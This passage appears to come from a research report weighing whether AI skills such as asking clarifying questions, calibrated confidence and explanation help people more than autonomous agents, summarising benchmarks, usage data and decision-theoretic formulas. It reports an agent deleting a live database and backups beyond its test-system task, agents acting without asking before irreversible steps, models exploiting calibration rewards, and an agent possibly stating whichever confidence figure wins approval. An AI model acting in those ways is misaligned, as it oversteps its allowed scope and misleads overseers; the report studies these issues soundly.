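Suppose, with invented figures, that tutoring and agentic skill correlate at 0.70, while general capability correlates at 0.80 with tutoring and 0.85 with agentic skill. Controlling for general capability, the partial correlation between tutoring and agentic skill is about 0.06. General capability therefore accounts for nearly all of the 0.70, which is weak evidence of any separate link between the two skills. If they correlated at 0.85 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.54, and the critics would have a much better case.

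Even this would compare only finished models, so it couldn't show what would happen if a developer trained one model to tutor. A skill can also rise with general capability and still help people far more than agents, so a high correlation doesn't refute the comparative claim. A low correlation doesn't show that a skill serves people, either. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, did not rise with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, but it would be useful in both an assistant and an agent. A rank correlation also ignores the size of improvements. More capable models might always be slightly better tutors, but it could still take many generations of models to make much difference to students.

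### Does support for human agency follow from capability?

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of behaviour that one might want from an assistant. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately through action. An AI model wrote requests from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 for each kind of behaviour. They gave these to 20 models, and another AI model graded each response by deducting points from ten.

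| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average | Some differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information | 12.8% | One Claude model scored 66.9%; twelve models scored under 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 23.3% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error in the user's text | 30.7% | Anthropic 34.8%, Google 22.2% |
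| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 38.7% | Anthropic 60.7%, OpenAI 21.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 30.5% | xAI 48.3%, other developers 27.7–33.1% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be a user's partner or professional adviser | 37.2% | All six Anthropic models were in the top eight |

Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that greater capability doesn't appear to consistently increase support for human agency. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0% on social boundaries, while the older Gemini 2 Flash scored 58.3%. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that consistently asked clarifying questions, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about half as high on this. A partial exception was avoiding value manipulation, where newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta tended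 to score higher, possibly because accepting a user's strange values is a form of following instructions.

These results suggest that ordinary progress won't reliably deliver this kind of help, which leaves room for people who want to work on it. But the benchmark mostly measures propensities, and the researchers say it measures a "tendency". The high-scoring Claude model asked fewer questions after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Such a phrase is very unlikely to have removed the model's ability to ask.

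The grading rules for encouraging learning also reward restraint more than teaching skill. A model loses seven points for giving the final answer, but only two for an explanation that is confusing or pitched at the wrong level. A model that teaches poorly but withholds the answer could therefore outscore one that teaches very well but reveals it. Correcting misinformation depends more on ability, since a model has to recognise an error before it can point it out.

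Ren and colleagues saw a similar difference between moral knowledge, which improved as capability rose, and tendencies such as sycophancy, which got worse. They warned against assuming that every propensity behaves this way. Still, some newer evidence suggests that behaviour doesn't reduce to one scale. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applied factor analysis to how agents act and write, and found that one set of features required two factors and the other required four. Models varied widely in how much they planned, and almost every OpenAI model planned less than average. A developer can apparently give agents a distinctive character, though planning is a different trait from helping people.

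A high score on HumanAgencyBench also may not always mean better help. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. They asked 468 people to assess a sample of the responses, and the AI grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For encouraging learning, it was only 0.29. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether people learn more or make better decisions.

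### How people use the same models

Usage data seem to offer a more direct way to separate helping people from replacing them. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts uses of Claude into automation and augmentation. Automation covers requests where the user hands over a task with little discussion, or only passes back feedback as Claude works. Augmentation covers learning, working on a task with Claude over several rounds, and asking Claude to check the user's work.

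The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on how people reach the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of the traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automation and only 12% was augmentation. On Claude.ai, the chat website, the two were nearly even. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) found that by November 2025 augmentation made up 52% of chats and automation 45%, while automation was still about three-quarters of programming interface traffic.

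In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation through the programming interface had fallen sharply by February, while augmentation in chats had risen slightly. The trade site PPC Land puts augmentation in chats at 53% and attributes the fall in automation to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic says that Claude Code, its coding agent, now supplies a large share of the programming interface's traffic and splits its work into small requests that the index labels as separate tasks. So the fall may not mean that companies have started working more closely with Claude.

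Small changes in these shares are also hard to interpret because Claude classifies the chats. When Appel and colleagues repeated their analysis using an older Claude model to classify chats, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. The automation share of chats fell by 4 percentage points in the next edition, which used a newer model.

The shares describe what people ask for, and the same ability can serve both kinds of request, so even perfectly accurate shares would not show that the underlying abilities are separable. A programmer may ask Claude to explain a fault, and a company's software may ask it to find and fix the same fault unsupervised. The index would count the first as augmentation and the second as automation, though both depend on understanding the code.

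The categories also don't correspond neatly to who receives the work or how autonomously the AI acts. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, although Claude has few decisions to make and the person who asked may be using the translation in work they direct themselves. Anthropic also sees requests made through the programming interface only as isolated pairs of input and output, so a request from a tutoring app may look like automation even when a student is reading the reply.

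The June edition comes closest to holding the model fixed. Anthropic (2026) rated how much decision-making users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical blog post, for example, took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. People who choose Claude Code may want to delegate more, so the product may not cause the whole gap, but differences in model ability can't explain much of it.

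## Is asking a person for clarification different from querying a subagent?

Claude Code sometimes asks a person questions even when they have handed it a whole job. Asking looks like a skill that serves people, since it leaves some of the decisions with them. Orchestrators and subagents can also ask each other questions. How similar these exchanges are depends on what the asker is missing and who can supply it.

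### When a question is worth asking

The statistician Dennis Lindley and the engineer Ronald Howard developed the theory of the value of information in the 1950s and 1960s. An agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to improve the result by more than the question costs. The expected improvement is:

VOI = E_r[max_a E(U | a, r)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an action, U is how good the result is, and r is the reply. To calculate the first term, the agent finds the best action after each possible reply, then averages the results, weighted by each reply's probability. The second term is the expected result of the best action without asking.

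*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case of an agent preparing a quarterly report. The user may mean calendar quarters or the company's fiscal quarters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent thinks calendar quarters are 60% likely, and that the right report is worth 100 and the wrong one 0.

| Choice | Chance of the right report | Cost of asking | Expected result |
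|---|---|---|---|
| Guess calendar quarters | 60% | 0 | 60 |
| Ask the user | 100% | 10 | 90 |
| Ask a subagent that is 70% accurate | 70% | 1 | 69 |
| Ask a subagent that is 95% accurate | 95% | 1 | 94 |

Whether the agent should ask the user or a subagent depends on which has better access to the information. The subagent is only 70% accurate because it has to guess what the user wants, perhaps from old emails. The user already knows, so asking them is worth the extra trouble. But if the agent is unsure about a fact, such as which of two files holds the final sales figures, a subagent that can open both files might be right 95% of the time, which would make it the better one to ask.

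The better choice also depends on how busy the user is. If the penalty for interrupting the user were 35 instead of 10, asking would yield only 65, and even the 70% subagent would be better.

A reply helps only if it could change what the agent does. If the subagent were 60% accurate or worse, the agent should choose calendar quarters whatever the subagent replied. At 60% accuracy, the reply would still contain about 0.03 bits of information, but it wouldn't improve the report. This matters for training because researchers often reward questions for the information they provide, which is easier to calculate than their effect on the result.

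### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained small language models to answer questions about financial tables and other texts. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. At each step, the model can think, ask the user a question or give its final answer. The user is played by another AI that knows what the user meant.

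Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One is for asking a useful question. An unchanging copy of the model estimates how probable the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation, and again without it:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A specific question such as "Which period are you asking about?" earns the model more reward than a vague one such as "Could you provide more context?", because the user responds to the vague one by only repeating the request. The other reward is for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for not asking when the request is clear.

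After this training, the larger model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. The same model with only supervised training never asked. Trained without the reward for timing, the model asked on 17% of ambiguous requests. Trained without the reward for useful questions, it still asked often, but its answers afterwards were less accurate. So knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are at least partly separate skills.

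The 26% is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Roughly three-fifths of the requests that prompted a question were therefore already clear, and a real user might well turn the questions off.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for agents that handle shopping and airline requests. They added a separate model, the clarifier, to ask the user questions on the agent's behalf. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 14.9% with an untrained one, which stepped in about four times per task. After training, the clarifier stepped in 1.3 times per task and the agent completed 17.8%. When the clarifier was instead rewarded for questions that another AI judged to be good, the agent completed 13.2%.

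Bug reports are a harder case because they may lack several things at once. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for it before a separate coding agent began work. They rewarded questions that were specific to the bug and asked for information that was likely to matter, that the report lacked and that the user could provide.

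The coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any questions and 41.6% with the full report. With CLARITI's questions it fixed 36.8%, about the same as with GPT-5's (35.6%), but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Without the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI's questions raised the success rate only to 24.4%.

This reward also depends on the recipient more than any other part of the training does. A typical user can share an error message but can't say in what order the program's internal components run. A subagent that can read the code may be able to work out that order, but it can't see what was on the user's screen. A model that has learned what to ask users would therefore still need to learn what to ask subagents. However, an AI played the user in all three experiments, and a real person may misunderstand a question or ignore it.

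### Testing agents on incomplete instructions

Agents on long jobs have more opportunities to go wrong before anybody notices. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 deliberately incomplete tasks from three existing agent benchmarks. An AI broke each complete instruction into pieces and deleted one or two, which concerned the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or background knowledge. Agents then attempted each incomplete task several times. The missing piece was critical if every attempt failed, and the agents could infer it if they reliably succeeded anyway.

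Pu and colleagues measured the benefit of asking by giving agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who would reveal only the missing pieces of a task. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all the complete tasks but only 38.7% of those with two pieces missing. The tool raised that second figure to 80.6%, and raised GPT-5.2's from 40.3% to 77.4%.

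Pu and colleagues use the value of information to describe the ideal agent, which asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs the interruption, the wait for a reply and the loss of the person's trust. They measured the benefits and counted the questions, but left putting both on one scale to later work.

The value of an answer also changes as the agent works. Gulati and colleagues took 84 of these tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They reasoned that an answer can't rescue the work an agent has already done on a wrong assumption. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then:

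VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

On one benchmark, agents solved 40% of tasks with an unclear goal when they got no help, and 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. When tasks had missing inputs instead, learning about them early helped less, raising success from 33% to 46%, but a small benefit remained until about halfway. Agents can sometimes find a missing file by searching the computer, but they can't find out what the user wanted that way if nobody wrote it down. Some of these comparisons involve only a few tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

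When the agents could choose when to ask, they asked at poor times. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, but their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, but newer research also favours asking early. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that asked all their questions before writing code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. One of the two models tested succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked everything first, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the figures were 29 and three.

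Agents also struggle to pick the right questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. In an older method, the model writes several versions of a program and asks about the differences between them, but many of these questions are unnecessary.

### Questions between AIs

Agent teams face much the same decision. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator that can do only two things, which are to delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. To delegate, it writes an instruction for a new subagent, selects the background information the subagent needs, and chooses its tools and model. The researchers express the orchestrator's aim as maximising

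E[success − λ × cost]

where success is 1 or 0, and λ sets how much a unit of cost matters. An orchestrator that follows this rule consults a subagent when the expected gain exceeds the price, just as the agent with the quarterly report should consult its user. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, AOrchestra solved 80% of the tasks on a benchmark of general assistant work, while the best of the other systems with that model solved 66%.

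Developers can train this kind of judgement too. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct results, low costs and workable plans. The orchestrator beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points across seven benchmarks.

In these systems the orchestrator queries its subagents. A subagent querying its orchestrator is closer to asking a user for clarification. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a subagent can pause when its task is ambiguous or it lacks an essential tool. It sends the orchestrator a message with its status, its request and the evidence for the request. The orchestrator can then change the subagent's goal, information, tools or budget, or stop it. If the subagent is allowed to continue, it keeps its earlier work and resumes from there.

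This system succeeded 9.1% more often, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative on three benchmarks of long tasks. Some of the gain may have come from extra tools or a larger budget rather than clearer goals. The researchers also used the subagents' requests to train the orchestrator to delegate better. So a subagent's good questions can make an agent team stronger even if no person sees them.

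This refutes the claim that only people benefit from an AI's ability to ask for clarification. Whether people benefit more than agents depends on who has the missing information. In the LHAW tests, only the simulated user was sure to have it, so an agent with no user to ask would have gained nothing from the tool. In an agent team, the orchestrator may have exactly the information a subagent lacks.

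Training may also carry over from asking people to querying subagents. The CIGAsk reward for useful questions requires a correct answer to compare against and a respondent, which need not be a person. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to tool use and search but have not yet shown that it works there.

### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on complex goals, but the increase was less steep. On the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, but they also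 let Claude act without approval more often.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its stops. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of the study.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Who could supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user, perhaps with advice from another AI |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Often another AI with access to the system |
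| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | Whoever controls the access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user, or someone the user has authorised |

On this reading, a subagent could replace the person for perhaps a fifth of the stops, and for the purely technical choices between approaches. Most of the rest concern what the user wants or allows.

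Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Independent data are also less favourable. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed coding sessions that developers had chosen to publish, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted slightly more often, and they corrected or objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. The two studies cover different users and may not count questions in the same way. A question wouldn't have prevented every correction, but users in the published sessions clearly did much more of the clarifying than Claude did.

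The software around a model also affects how often it asks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project, each worded in 32 ways. Some wordings left the action or its target unclear, and some put the action where a mistake would do more damage. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding tool. The researchers suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask. The model's weights were the same in both tools, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap.

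The choice of model mattered even more. Inside OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. All the agents asked more as the target became less clear, but the possible damage barely changed their behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread and be irreversible. Given the value of information, they should have asked much more in the dangerous cases, because a wrong guess would do more harm.

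### What is specific to people

When an agent needs to know what its user wants, the user is usually the best source, as in the example of the quarterly report. But a subagent that has read years of the user's messages might also predict the answer quite well.

The user's authority is harder to replace. If the user agrees to let the agent delete a database, the agent learns what the user wants and also gets permission to act. If a subagent replies that the user would probably agree, the agent gets only information. The formula can account for this by penalising unauthorised actions regardless of their outcome, but then only permission removes the penalty, however good the prediction is.

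An orchestrator's authority over its subagents comes from a person, so it can't properly approve more than that person allowed. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups. Even if the agent had been a subagent and its orchestrator had approved the deletion, it would still have been unacceptable, because the job covered only the test system.

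People's attention is also scarcer than a subagent's. A company can pay to run another hundred subagents, but a user who has to answer a hundred questions will stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and that share fell to about 5% late in long sessions. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

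Anthropic has therefore handed most of these questions to the checker, which sends some of them back to the user. The company tested its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, whether a command is dangerous is largely a factual matter, and an AI that never tires may well judge it better than the user would. The change also lets Claude work alone for longer. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks what they want than when it asks them to check one command after another.

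### If the agent can predict the answer

Critics can reply that an agent will need to ask less as it gets to know its user, and for routine choices they are probably right. In the quarterly report example, asking the user yields 90, so the agent should stop asking once it is more than 90% sure of the answer. The ability to predict people's preferences would then make the agent more autonomous, and it would need to ask questions only until it knew its user well.

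But how confident the agent must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong guess yielded −1,000 instead of 0. At 95% confidence, guessing would yield 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, half of what asking yields. Guessing would be better only if the agent were more than 99% sure and its stated confidence were accurate.

An agent sometimes can't predict a person's preference because the person hasn't formed one yet. They may not know which of two designs they prefer until they have seen both and thought about what each would rule out. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that Claude often fails to predict what its users will accept, even after reading the request and working out an approach. Users' wishes also change, and an agent that never asks may be slow to notice.

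Even an agent that can perfectly predict a person's decision may still need their permission to act. An estate agent who knows that a client will accept an offer still has to ask before selling the house. The client could authorise the estate agent in advance to accept any offer above a certain price, and users can give AI agents similar standing permissions. Many Claude Code users now have the automatic checker because it is the default, though they can turn it off. So the number of decisions an agent must bring back to a person depends on the rules people set as well as on how well the agent can ask or predict.

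## Does well-calibrated confidence help people, or help agents act alone?

An agent that predicts its user's wishes instead of asking needs to know how often its predictions are right, and so does a person deciding whether to trust it. Good calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, should therefore help both, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. But people have beliefs of their own, and a probability that is accurate on average can still lead a particular person to the wrong decision.

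### Measuring calibration

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence. They find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's size. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

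Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right (all figures invented):

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination. They often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A and C score 0.5, the same as chance, and B scores about 0.71.

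### When an agent can act without checking

Suppose an agent gains G if it acts correctly, loses L if it acts wrongly, and gets nothing if it stops and hands the task to a person. If its chance of being right is p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the agent should act without checking only if it is more than 90% sure.

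An agent that is right on 75% of such tasks but 95% sure of every one always acts alone, and loses an average of 15 per task. Lowering its confidence to 75% on every task would make it perfectly calibrated, and it would never act alone. If it instead learned to separate the half of its tasks where it is right 95% of the time from the half where it is right 55% of the time, it would act alone on the first half and gain an average of 5 on each. Its owner could then leave it alone with half the work, even though it couldn't solve any more tasks than before.

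Calibration mainly keeps an overconfident agent from taking harmful actions, and the agent also needs discrimination before it can safely do more. An underconfident agent would gain from calibration alone, because it hands over tasks it could have done. Underconfident agents seem rarer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident only on the easiest.

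Coding agents can be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge their own fixes for 100 software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gave its fixes an average 77% chance of working, but only 22% worked. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%. A standard method of rescaling stated confidence to match real success rates cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But its AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates would presumably be near 35%, and an agent that needed 90% confidence to act would hardly ever do so.

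Training can improve discrimination as well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step how likely its whole attempt was to succeed, so that it could choose to continue, check or hand over to a person. On simulated household tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The agent became good at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less good at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task.

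A single confidence figure also can't show why an agent is unsure. The task may be hard, or the user may have left something out, and the agent needs to ask the user only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore prompted agents to give two figures, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. If the second figure reached 0.5, the agent had to ask. Half of the test requests lacked details. On household tasks, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, was 73% higher for agents that gave two figures than for agents that gave one.

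The drawback was a small drop in task success, from 28.6% to 27.0% averaged over five models and five benchmarks. Matsnev noticed that much of the agents' reasoning went to whether the request was complete. Action confidence also remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1. The agent itself acts on both confidence figures without anyone else having to read them.

### Training models to state their confidence

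Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating a confidence q equal to p. Its expected reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first y, a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers at 0% confidence.

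Damani and colleagues tested this on questions about sets of paragraphs, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after theirs, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the corresponding ECE figures were 0.46 and 0.21, so much of the improvement carried over, but the model was still badly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can exploit poorly designed versions of the reward, which lowers accuracy, mainly on harder questions.

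Well-calibrated confidence can inform people, who can read it in the model's words and digits, but it can also improve the model's answers without human help. Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote.

### When a person should accept advice

A person with an AI adviser can accept its answer or do the work themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, count a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as −β. Doing the work costs the person λ in effort, and they get it right with probability a. Accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β, and doing the work is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ, so the person should accept when

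p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

For someone who never errs (a = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. This is the same calculation the agent makes, except that the person's alternative to trusting the AI's answer is doing the work themselves rather than doing nothing. An orchestrator could use the same formula to decide whether to redo a subagent's work.

Bansal and colleagues reasoned from this that if people redo everything below the threshold, the AI's accuracy there is wasted. A less accurate AI could therefore be a better teammate if it were right more often when it was confident. They trained simple classifiers to maximise the team's expected score instead of accuracy, and compared them with classifiers trained in the usual way. On data they constructed to illustrate the point, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the team's actual score rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

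The evidence from real data is much weaker. On four datasets about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the new training usually raised the expected score, which gives credit in proportion to the classifier's confidence in the right answer, but it lowered the actual score on all four. On one credit dataset the classifier learned to give low confidence to every prediction, so the person had to decide every case and the team scored 0.5, compared with 0.575 using the ordinary classifier. The most accurate AI needn't be the best teammate, but it was the better one on these datasets. The people were also simulated, and they always treated the AI's stated confidence as accurate.

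### Why an accurate probability can mislead

People often don't know how confident a model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. The people were much worse calibrated, mostly because they trusted the answers too much.

Showing people the AI's probability may not be enough for them to decide well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a rational person can be unable to make the best decisions even with a perfectly calibrated AI. The AI's probability is right on average across all the cases that receive it, but it may be wrong for the cases in which the person already feels confident.

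In an invented and deliberately extreme example, a doctor should treat patients who have more than a 50% chance of benefiting. The table below shows the true chance for four equally large groups of patients.

| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 15% | 75% |
| Doctor is confident | 65% | 45% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the figure in its heading. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the rows average 45% and 55%. To make the best decisions, though, a confident doctor would have to treat when the AI's estimate is 40% and refuse when it is 60%. That policy would be right for 70% of patients, but no sensible doctor would follow it. A doctor who always responds to higher confidence by becoming more willing to treat can be right for at most 67.5%.

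Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned with a person's if higher confidence from either one never goes with a lower chance of the predicted outcome. One way to achieve this is to recalibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would ask how confident the doctor was and then show 15%, 75%, 65% or 45%, and the doctor could simply follow that number.

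*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea in an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards they showed so that people's confidence matched the AI's better in some groups than in others. Among people whose first guess was poor, the chance of ending with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two well-aligned groups than in the third.

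That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's confidence, because the groups also saw differently biased cards. A more informative fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI using other players' stated confidence. This raised the chance of a best final guess by only about 2 points, and the evidence was weak for people who had started with a poor guess. The researchers expect more from a finer adjustment with more data. So far, fitting the AI's confidence to players in general, rather than to each individual, looks like a real but small improvement.

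### Do AI readers need the same help?

An AI reader's own beliefs also affect how it interprets other people's probabilities. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, then told them another model's answer and that model's accuracy. Gemma 3 changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. Models also gave opposing advice more weight than probability theory justifies. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents rated malicious advice far below helpful advice when asked to rate it, but otherwise tended to trust their advisers naively.

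Newer models vary a lot in how well they judge when to trust a partner. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated scenarios in which they had to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a needless test in 29 of 32 scenarios where it should have gone ahead. Telling the models the exact probabilities fixed some of their mistakes and caused others.

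Presenting confidence well therefore benefits AI readers as well as people. But developers have easier ways to help an AI reader. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a small model looked for a prize in one of three boxes. It could accept a penalty to check a box, or commit to one. It followed the best strategy in 23% of games, and in 94% once the prompt stated the odds. The gain was slight on factual questions, where the odds came from the model's own rescaled confidence.

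Software can also follow rules that no person would accept. Given enough past cases, a simple program could learn the doctor's table and treat at 40% but not at 60%. A developer can retrain an orchestrator that misreads its subagents, or have ordinary code compare the reported confidence with a threshold. Nobody can retrain a hospital's doctors that way, so the AI has to adapt to them. An AI's knowledge of its own error rate is equally useful whether it advises people or acts alone, but fitting that knowledge to a particular person's beliefs probably helps people more than it helps agents acting alone.

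An agent that needs someone's approval could also use the ability to predict how that person will react to a figure like "60%", because it could then give whichever figure will get approval. The Brier score penalises this only if somebody later checks whether the figures were accurate.

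## Do explanations written for people also serve a model's own reasoning?

Many models write out reasons before reaching an answer, so critics of differential development can point out that agents routinely produce explanations for their own use. When an AI adviser already has a probability and adds its reasons, those reasons seem to be mainly for people, since the model no longer needs them to reach its answer.

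"Explanation" can mean three kinds of text here. Suppose a model is working out why a company's website crashes every Monday. It writes pages of guesses, tests and dead ends to help it find the cause. It then writes a short account to help the manager understand the cause, and a note giving another AI the file names and commands it lacks for the repair. The critics are right if a model that gets better at writing one of these gets better at all of them.

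### How written steps improve an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a round of calculation on the previous layer's results. If the model must answer immediately, it can do only as many rounds in sequence as it has layers. But any tokens it writes first become part of the text it reads on the next pass, so it can continue the calculation from there. With L layers and n tokens written before the answer, the maximum rises from L rounds to about (n + 1) × L. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 layers that wrote 50 tokens first could do up to 5,100 rounds in sequence instead of 100.

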